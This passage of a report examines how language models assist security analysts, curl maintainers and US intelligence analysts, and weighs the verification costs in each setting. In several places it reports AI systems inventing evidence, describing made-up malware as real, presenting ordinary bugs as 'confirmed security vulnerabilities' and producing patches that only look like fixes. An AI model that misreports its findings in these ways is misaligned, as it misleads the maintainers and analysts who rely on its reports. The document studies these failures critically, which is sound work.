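After an investigation, analysts also have to write a short summary of the incident for colleagues, managers, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could help, with 18 analysts at Google and 50 past incidents. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

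In the first part, analysts compared the model's summary of an incident with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in 42% of the AI summaries and missing details in 35%. One AI summary suggested that the security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. A manager who read that could badly underestimate the incident.

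In the second part, analysts wrote summaries either from scratch or by editing an AI draft. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. The analysts reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts. Five of 13 analysts thought the quality of their summaries was better with the AI, five thought it was better without it, and three saw no difference.

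Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. This is the study's most favourable result for AI, but it measures preference, and nobody counted the remaining errors. The comparison also favoured the AI because the original summaries came from ordinary working days in 2022 and 2023, while the people editing the drafts knew that researchers would study their work. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from a blank page in the same experiment.

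Writing the summary can also help analysts check their investigation. One participant valued it for confirming that they had answered the original questions and followed every lead. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that SOCs should have analysts practise explaining their decisions more often. If an AI drafts the summary, analysts may save a minute of typing but lose some of that practice.

### Whether the explanation matches the attack

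Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, compared models' explanations with a record of the events. They collected system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only harmless activity. They staged 25 of these and took the rest from a public dataset that included an account of the attacks. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the logs for attacks and explained what they found.

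When a model correctly found an attack, another model scored its explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the record. The average was 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was real and 4.64 for spotting an attacker moving between machines. Two researchers also rated a sample of 30 explanations and gave slightly higher scores on average. So the explanations of real attacks were mostly accurate, though they may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

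The scores also leave out false alarms. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught all five attacks in the public data, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 145 harmless log extracts as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. At these rates, if one extract in 100 contained an attack, about nine in ten of the extracts GPT-5 flagged would be harmless, and most of the explanations an analyst read would describe attacks that never happened.

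Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names that sounded suspicious. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence". An analyst can check that reason by looking at what the task does. Someone with access to the model can also give the task a neutral name and see whether the alarm disappears. The researchers didn't test attackers who try to fool the models, but an attacker could presumably choose neutral names too.

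Different models usually made different mistakes. For 350 of the false alarms, only one or two of the five models made the mistake, so disagreement between models could warn an analyst to look more closely. All five models now have successors, which may raise fewer false alarms.

### What verification costs

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations centres, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 64 opinions about efficiency, 54 were positive. One self-described senior analyst said that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two.

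Ten posts described extra work instead. One person's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Another person used a model to write text patterns for firewall rules but, after checking and correcting them, wasn't sure this had saved any time.

Of 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. One person made up the name of a piece of malware, and the model described it as if it were real. Another complained that models invent evidence to support a wrong conclusion. Invented evidence is particularly time-consuming to check, because the analyst may have to search the logs thoroughly to be sure that an entry doesn't exist.

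The researchers couldn't confirm that the posters worked in security, and people who post about AI on Reddit may be unusually interested in it. The posts also can't show whether faster triage was as accurate as before. But they suggest which AI output people find manageable to check. Among posts about how people were already using these tools, 28% mentioned writing scripts and search queries, compared with 18% for triage and incident response. An analyst can often test a script by running it, but may have to investigate an alert to confirm a verdict on it.

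*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that had more success than the Sandia pilot in getting analysts to use its tools. Two researchers spent six months working in a company's SOC, where they and the analysts built language model tools, including one for finding the root cause of an incident. The analysts were sceptical at first but kept using the tools. The paper also describes an earlier ten-month study of 45 analysts, who mostly used GPT-4 to interpret commands, scripts and system data rather than to make decisions for them.

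Analysts can keep using a tool that misleads them, so continued use shows only that the tool fits their work. A SOC could test whether its tool misleads analysts with its own closed cases, as Moosmann and colleagues did. It would include cases that the AI got wrong, give some analysts the AI's explanations and others only the logs, and compare how many errors each group caught and how long each took.

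## AI reports of security flaws sent to software maintainers

Software maintainers, who look after a program's code, have to separate real problems from false alarms, as analysts do when triaging alerts. But maintainers know their code better than almost anyone, and they can often run a test to check a claim about it.

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and other software can build it in. It has about 176,000 lines of code and runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps 30 billion installations in all. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, has published an unusually detailed record of the security reports that people send to the project. In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers assessed these reports, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

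For each report, the maintainers decide whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. A bug is any mistake in the program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. A confirmed vulnerability gets a severity rating (low, medium, high or critical) and a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list of security flaws that security teams around the world follow.

### A report with an invented crash

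In May 2025, the curl project received a report of a flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that delivers web pages. The report included a proof of concept, which is code meant to demonstrate the flaw, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function the report blamed didn't exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. Stenberg (2026) seems to describe the same report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* and adds that the crash doesn't happen.

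Stenberg said that he wasted "far too much time" on the report, partly because he had little experience of such reports. The report contained all the evidence a maintainer would want, but the debugger output was only text, which a language model can write as easily as an argument. Searching the code for the function's name would have exposed the problem in seconds. The report was easy to verify, in Fok and Weld's sense, but only for a reader who questioned the evidence.

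### The end of the bounty and the rise in quality

curl used to pay a bounty of $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. When finding a flaw took days of work, few people sent in guesses. With a language model, a guess cost almost nothing, and reporters labelled nearly every one critical. Stenberg asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

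The table shows Stenberg's own figures for the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) gives the figure for 2025, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the one for April 2026, and the other two come from the talk that Brockmeier describes.

| Period | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| Before AI reports | About 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | About 5% |
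| Around the end of the bounty | 1 in 20 or 30 |
| April 2026 | 15% to 16% |

Ending the bounty was one of several changes that may have contributed to the recovery. The project also moved its reporting system to GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and a month later moved it back to HackerOne, a platform for security reports. The models were improving too. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's bounty can't explain. Better models probably explain it, although ending the bounty may have put off some people who were only after the money.

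The confirmation rate returned to roughly its old level, but the reports that weren't confirmed were different. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that about 43% of reports during 2026 described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, more than half of all reports therefore identified a real problem, although maintainers still rejected most claims of a vulnerability. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

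Because the number of reports also rose, the project confirmed far more vulnerabilities than before. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 18 September 2026 that the project had published 45 that year and had at least 20 more waiting.

### The Mythos scan of curl

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Mythos, because it was good at finding security flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg describes what happened when someone with access scanned curl with it and sent him the report in May.

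The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The security team spent several hours on them and reached different verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 1 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 |
| False positive | 3 |

All three false positives described shortcomings that curl's documentation for programmers already mentions. According to the report's notes on method, the model had checked every finding by rereading the source code. That is a sensible way to find out what the code does, but it can't show that the behaviour is a mistake, because that depends on what curl has promised its users.

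The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, which Stenberg found very well explained, with hardly any false positives. He presumes the model included only bugs for which its confidence was fairly high. Another possible reason is that bugs are easier to judge from the code alone. He notes, for example, that AI tools can find code that contradicts the comment beside it or breaks the rules of a protocol. Judging whether something is a vulnerability also requires knowing how people use the program and what an attacker could gain.

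Five findings are too few to measure how good Mythos is at finding security flaws. Other AI tools had already scanned curl and led to between 200 and 300 fixes, so many of the easier bugs were gone.

The maintainers knew things that weren't in the report. They knew the documentation, though a model could have read that too, since it is public. They also had a good idea of how people use curl. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models find combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or faults so obvious that any programmer would notice them immediately. The maintainers could also compare a finding with their own past decisions on severity.

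Finally, they considered the work a CVE creates for other people. Security teams around the world have to update their software each time one is issued, so the maintainers don't want to issue one for a danger that exists only in theory. A model could learn how they have weighed this in the past, but somebody still has to decide how large a risk must be to justify an alert.

### What a proof of concept settles

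In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, ideally a self-contained program that the security team can run to see the problem occur. The maintainers can later turn it into a permanent test for the fix. Reproducers used to be hard to write, but Stenberg says they now take "just a prompt or two" with AI.

A good AI report can save maintainers a lot of time. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability in curl using OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source projects for flaws. Tong's report included a complete reproducer, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours, according to Stenberg.

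In November, the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, along with reproducers. The results were less impressive:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to a real problem, but only five were vulnerabilities, partly because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. One finding was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

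A reproducer settles some of a maintainer's questions and leaves others open:

| Question | What running the reproducer shows |
|---|---|
| Does the program behave as the report describes? | Yes or no, for the version and settings tested |
| Is the behaviour documented or intended? | Nothing; the maintainer has to check the documentation |
| Would anyone use the program this way? | Nothing; this takes knowledge of the users |
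| How serious is it? | One possible result, but not how likely it is in real use |
| Has a patch fixed it? | Whether this test still fails, but not whether a similar one would |

The open questions can take months to settle. In December 2025, curl fixed a real bug in how it checks website certificates and added tests for it. The maintainers didn't issue a CVE number, because the bug could cause harm only under a series of very unlikely conditions. Nobody disputed what the code did, but the reporter disagreed with the maintainers' decision and appealed to MITRE, which handled the dispute. MITRE first contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and sided with the maintainers on 24 June.

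The maintainers can also change their minds about a report. In April 2026, they confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was just a bug, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 April. A model that mistakes one for the other isn't necessarily being careless, and Stenberg says that human reporters also have difficulty telling them apart.

A reproducer also can't show that no flaws remain. A maintainer can run one to check a reported flaw, but has no such test to run when a tool reports no flaws. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes a case from August 2026. Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. A day later, he posted that the security company Aisle had reported 29 findings. Aisle's scan led to six CVEs. Fort was writing for Aisle, which has an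 interest in telling this story, but Stenberg's posts were public.

### Why better reports take longer to assess

"Higher quality reports take more time", according to one of Stenberg's slides from October 2026. According to another slide, each issue takes hours to days of work, although the fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

Reports with better evidence create more work for maintainers, who can close an invented report as soon as they find one false claim. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the steps for a report that survives this check: verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss all this with the reporter. Borderline cases are harder still, because the report may be technically correct and wrong only about whether the problem matters for security.

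Stenberg's account is an experienced maintainer's impression, not a measurement. His team confirmed the high-severity flaw within hours, so good reports aren't always slow to assess. Perhaps the clearest cases have become faster to judge while a growing number of borderline ones take up the time. A project could check this by recording the hours spent on each report and comparing them by verdict.

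The way AI reports are written adds to maintainers' work. Stenberg says every AI report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. He wants a short opening paragraph, written by a person, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. This also tests the reporter, because someone who can't write it probably doesn't understand the flaw. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, he writes that he suspects some people who send AI-written code changes paste in long explanations for the same reason.

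That letter also describes a period when about ten new reports arrived each day. If each took three hours, they would take 30 hours a day, more than half the combined working hours of a team of seven. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them.

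The label a reporter gives a finding also affects how soon maintainers have to deal with it. In September, Aisle sent curl 160 well-explained issues that it said were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that most were real bugs and fixed the ones they wanted to, in whatever order they liked, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 25 September. The 36 ordinary bugs that Anthropic's scanner labelled as vulnerabilities were much more urgent, because maintainers can't safely postpone work on a claimed vulnerability. Labelling these as bugs would have saved time without changing the explanations.

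### Filtering findings before maintainers see them

Scanning code now costs much less than checking the results. One of Stenberg's slides quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour. Contrast sells security products, and the half hour is an assumption, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

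GitHub now requires people who report flaws in its own products to validate AI-assisted findings before submitting them and to include a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub can also close reports about problems on its published list of exclusions, which may damage the reporter's standing on HackerOne.

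The second half of the proof-of-concept rule is more useful than the first. The 45 findings sent to curl came with reproducers, so a rule that only required working code would have let most of them through. But an outside reporter may not know enough to judge the effect on security. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that the hard part is now deciding which findings are real, and that outsiders can't help much with this unless the maintainers already trust them.

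Aisle's work on curl suggests that outsiders can earn that trust. Its scans have led to 35 published vulnerabilities, and one of its engineers contributed the fourth-highest number of code changes to curl in 2026. That engineer presumably knows much about what curl's maintainers consider a vulnerability.

A company can also have its own reviewers check the scanner's findings before maintainers see them. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot called MDASH, described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which went privately to six open-source projects, an average of 16.5 per project.

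This spares maintainers a lot of reading, but the number 99 doesn't show how well the filter works. Readers would also need to know how many of the 99 the maintainers confirmed and how many of the findings it removed were real flaws, because a filter could look very accurate just by discarding everything doubtful.

Public counts need the same care. Trail of Bits, a security company that uses AI to look for bugs in open-source software, listed these totals for 70 codebases in late October 2026:

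| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| "Reported + confirmed" | 1,357 |
| Fix proposed | 213 |
| Fix merged | 466 |
| Total potential bugs reported | 2,036 |

The three categories add up exactly to the total, which includes reports that maintainers closed during triage. The first category therefore probably contains every report that doesn't have a fix yet, whether or not anyone has confirmed it, so the 67% is probably not a confirmation rate. The merged fixes are better evidence because projects have accepted those changes, though a merged fix doesn't show that the problem was a vulnerability. Merged fixes cover 23% of the reports, and that share could rise as projects work through the rest.

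According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week examining curl and listed 22 issues. The maintainers were by then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

Filtering each reporter's findings separately also doesn't stop duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. A report could pass a strict filter and still be the fifth one a maintainer has read about the same bug.

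### Whether AI-written patches work

Maintainers would have less to do if a report came with a fix that worked. In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, who heads a research group at the password-manager company 1Password, discusses a study that tested whether AI could write such fixes. The researchers chose six severe vulnerabilities that were less than two months old, because published fixes for older ones might have been in a model's training data. About half of the patches failed.

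They called the failures "fix-like artifacts", meaning patches that look like fixes but aren't. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, and patches for ordinary bugs might do better or worse. Still, a failure rate near half means someone has to check every patch meant to fix a severe flaw.

Stenberg's opinion of AI patches has improved a little. In February 2026, he said they were never good. Some of the patches that came with the 45 findings in November were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the findings arrived, 11 of the problems they identified were still unfixed.

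Rerunning the reproducer is a useful first check on a patch, but it isn't enough, because the patch might block the one input in the test and leave the underlying mistake in place. Stenberg says that as soon as curl publishes a fix, people use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. Maintainers could run the same kind of search before releasing a fix.

Stenberg's guide still asks reporters to include a patch, even an imperfect one, because it usually helps the team understand the problem. A patch can therefore be useful as an explanation even if it isn't good enough to release.

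## Intelligence reports written with AI

A curl maintainer can often test a claim about the code by running a program, but an intelligence officer who forecasts what a foreign government will do next month usually has to wait to learn whether the forecast was right. Long before language models, intelligence services had rules for explaining such judgements, so that readers who couldn't test them could at least see what they were based on.

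In the United States, these rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Congress called for common standards in 2004, after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024).

### Words of probability and kinds of statement

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets nine standards for "tradecraft", or professional technique. For example, reports must describe the quality of their sources, consider alternative explanations and note when a judgement differs from an earlier one. The directive also gives fixed meanings to words that express probability.

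| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts should keep to one set of probability terms, and a report that mixes sets needs a disclaimer. Fixed ranges also make it possible to score forecasts. If an agency calls 200 events "likely", roughly 110 to 160 of them should happen, so a single one that doesn't happen is little evidence of poor forecasting.

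Confidence in a judgement depends on the evidence and logic behind it, and is separate from likelihood. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To keep readers from confusing the two, ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Reports also have to separate information from assumptions and judgements. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team sees an espionage suspect drive through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. Those details are information, while "drove evasively" is a judgement. That judgement depends on the assumption that the suspect was driving, so a later report that someone else was driving should change it.

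### Sources the judgement depends on

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one. They also describe anything that affects the source's credibility, such as its access to the facts, its motives or its age. The directive encourages analysts to summarize the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

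Under ICD 206, an endnote should cite the most original source available in a usable form. This helps avoid counting many pages that repeat one source as separate evidence. Background reading that didn't affect the analysis goes in a separate, optional list. This distinguishes the sources an analyst relied on from those that are merely relevant, which a program can't do if it finds citations after a model has written its answer.

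Some readers can't check the sources, however much they know. Agencies may have to alter or remove source details in versions of a report for readers with lower security clearances, and they remove those details from public versions.

### What analysts have to record about AI tools

In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information, such as news articles, social media posts and satellite images that companies sell. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 document that wasn't public, and that it covers material generated by AI. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, the earlier version didn't mention AI. (OSINT is open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from public and commercial information.)

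The new standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to judge. Zubic, in *ICS 206–01*, lists what analysts should record:

- the name of the tool
- measures of its performance, such as precision and recall
- the origin of its training data
- the model version and relevant settings

Analysts may be unable to supply all of this for a commercial model, since companies often disclose little about their training data.

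Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, quotes the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns what the user asked for, but not which articles the model found or whether it read any. The example as Mason quotes it also omits the model version.

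A saved copy of the output is more useful than a record of the model version and settings, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day even when those are unchanged. ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, and it gives the transcript of a chat session as an example. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the rule fits a chatbot's answer just as well.

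A report that cites the tool also needs to cite the evidence. If a model summarises a news article, readers need the article to check the facts.

### One judgement for three readers

In this invented example, analysts must judge whether the country of Norvia will ban wheat exports. They have an embassy report, satellite images and 60 local news articles, which a language model has translated and summarised. The directives' requirements fit three levels of detail, though the directives don't prescribe three separate documents.

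| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Policymaker | Norvia is likely to ban wheat exports before 31 March. The main alternative, a quota, is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in these judgements because no source has told us what the cabinet thinks. A ban would cause shortages in two neighbouring countries that buy most of their wheat from Norvia. |
| Reviewer | The judgement depends most on a trade ministry official who told our embassy about a draft order. The official supports a ban and may exaggerate its chances. Satellite images show fewer grain trains reaching the port, which would also fit a rail strike. Four newspapers predict a ban, but all rely on one news agency story. We assume that the cabinet will follow the ministry's advice. If it doesn't, a quota is likely. |
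| Another analyst | **1.** Embassy report: number, title, date, page and classification. The official saw the draft order but doesn't attend cabinet meetings.<br>**2.** Satellite images: provider, dates, location and resolution.<br>**3.** News agency story: original text, date, link and saved copy. It quotes one unnamed official.<br>**4.** Language model: name, version, settings, prompt, known error rate and saved output. An analyst who reads the language checked the translation of the story in note 3. |

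The headline uses "likely" and "unlikely" because they belong to the same set of terms, and it states confidence in a separate sentence. Software could check both, but checking whether "likely" is the right word would be much harder.

| Level | What a language model can supply | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | A clear draft in the approved terms, with possible consequences | That the analysts would give the same probability without the draft, and can defend it |
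| Source summary | A comparison of the sources, a warning that the newspapers share an origin, and other explanations for the missing trains | What the official knows and wants, whether there was a strike, and whether the main assumption is reasonable |
| Source notes | Titles, dates and links, and a search for the original story | That each note leads to the right document, that the document supports the claim, and that the key sentence is translated correctly |

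The software should record the model's version and settings automatically, because a model can be wrong about its own version.

Suppose the model translated "the government may consider a ban" as "the government will impose a ban". The policymaker couldn't find the mistake from the headline and summary, but another analyst could by opening the story in note 3.

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a task that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe foreign governments themselves or interpret everything agencies collect. The policymaker in this example therefore relies on someone else to check the notes. If the analyst passes on the model's draft unread, the policymaker has delegated the judgement to a model, perhaps without knowing it.

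### What the directive on AI adds

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, covers the AI itself. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025. Several of its rules affect how agencies explain reports:

- Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions based on AI.
- They must be able to review, challenge and reject what an AI recommends.
- Agencies have to tell recipients when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.
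- Where relevant, agencies have to design AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.
- Agencies have to keep the link between an AI's inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable, and audit the AI periodically.

The fourth rule requires only that tools allow analysts to meet the standards, not that the tools' output meet them. A tool could satisfy the rule by linking each statement to a document, even if some of the documents didn't support the statements.

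"Substantially influenced" is also hard to apply. The model in the Norvia example didn't suggest the judgement, but it translated all the news articles and could have left out the one that mattered. McMahon points out that analysts may not know when AI helped produce the findings they use.

Most of ICD 505 doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, as long as agencies use it unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. The disclosure rule might therefore not apply to an analyst who puts a public news article into a free chatbot. ICS 206-01 would still require a citation if the chatbot's answer became a source for the report.

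### Whether AI can meet the standards

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst who wrote the report while at Harvard's Belfer Center, examined two of the nine standards in detail: separating information from assumptions and judgements, and analysing alternatives. To meet them, an AI tool would have to link to original documents, mark exact quotations, and describe facts without adding interpretive words such as "evasively" unless asked. When it did interpret the facts, it would have to give its reasons and revise them when new information arrived. It would also have to explain why each alternative was weaker than the main judgement.

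McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do this. These two standards were chosen because they seemed easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample dataset, but the report gives no test results.

Many of McMahon's conditions concern the answer's layout, and current models follow requested formats well. It is harder to know whether the assumptions a model lists are the ones its judgement depended on. Under ICD 203, reports should explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong, and analysts could ask the model the same question, much as a pharmacist could ask the assistant about a customer who doesn't take lisinopril. If they told the model that Norvia's cabinet usually ignores the trade ministry and it still rated a ban as likely, the source summary would need correcting.

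McMahon also wants ICD 203 to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The report cites studies in which other professionals let an AI's judgement replace their own. ICD 505, which ODNI issued seven months later, makes staff accountable for analysis that uses AI, but it doesn't require them to reach their own view.

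The CIA wants to build tradecraft standards into its software. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with those standards. Ellis said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But a key judgement is the conclusion of the analysis, so an analyst who starts from a model's draft sees an answer before working one out.

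Analysts could write down their own probability estimate before opening the draft. This would show how often the model changed their minds. It might not stop them from neglecting their own knowledge, though, since people in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment neglected theirs even after making an initial choice.

Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. In the remarks that Defense One reports, Ellis doesn't make that claim, name the report's subject, or explain how anyone checked it.

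A tool that both writes a draft and checks it against the standards could miss the same error at both stages. For example, it might flag a sentence for combining "likely" with "high confidence" but miss the mistranslation the sentence is based on. Automatic format checks would save reviewers some work, but they would still need to check the sources.

### The pressure to publish quickly

Analysts short of time may accept a fluent draft without checking it, as a participant in the PaperTrail study at NASA admitted doing. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the harm seldom shows up as an immediate error. If so, an agency that looked only for mistakes in its first AI-assisted reports could miss the problem.

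The rules balance speed against checking. ICD 203 requires reports to arrive in time for readers to act on them. In a crisis, ICD 206 allows an agency to send out a report without full source information, as long as it reissues it with the sources within 30 days. A policymaker might therefore act on an AI-assisted judgement weeks before anyone outside the agency could see its sources. An agency could reduce this risk by not allowing the exception for judgements that a model drafted, or by requiring a second analyst to open the main sources before the report goes out.

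Others worry more about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, proposes investments and policy changes to rebuild intelligence work around software, and warns that agencies could otherwise become obsolete. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, takes a similar view, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

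There is little public evidence to settle the disagreement. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents how to verify language models' compliance with ICD 203 as an open research question. The directives state what agencies must do and the officials describe what they expect, but neither includes data on whether AI makes reports more accurate or helps readers catch errors.

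### How consistently people apply the standards

Measuring whether a model meets the standards requires a reliable way to score its reports. ODNI has a rating scale for this. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the scale is reliable, meaning that different raters give the same report similar scores, and valid, meaning that the scores reflect the quality of the analysis.

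In a 2019 study, Marcoci and colleagues tested how reliably 15 people could rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on ICD 203. Individual ratings were unreliable even though the raters had been trained, but averages across several raters were much more reliable. The researchers recommend at least three raters for each report.

A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, where 0 means pure noise and 1 means perfect consistency, the average of *k* raters has this reliability:

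*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For example, if *r* is 0.4, the reliability is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67, with three raters and about 0.77 with five. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Three copies of the same language model would probably share many errors, so averaging their scores could make the result look more reliable than it is.

Raters can agree on their scores without giving higher scores to the reports that turn out to be right. A model could learn to state its assumptions, list alternatives and use the approved terms, and raters could agree that it did this well, even if its forecasts hadn't improved. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes once they are known, which the fixed probability ranges make possible.

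An agency's view of its own work can change. In February 2026, the CIA retracted or substantially revised 19 human-written reports from the previous decade that it said had failed its tradecraft standards and had not been independent of political considerations (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. The reports had presumably passed a review before publication, so either the first reviewers missed serious faults or the later ones applied the standards differently. If the CIA trains software to check drafts on its past decisions, it will have to choose which reviewers' decisions the software should follow.
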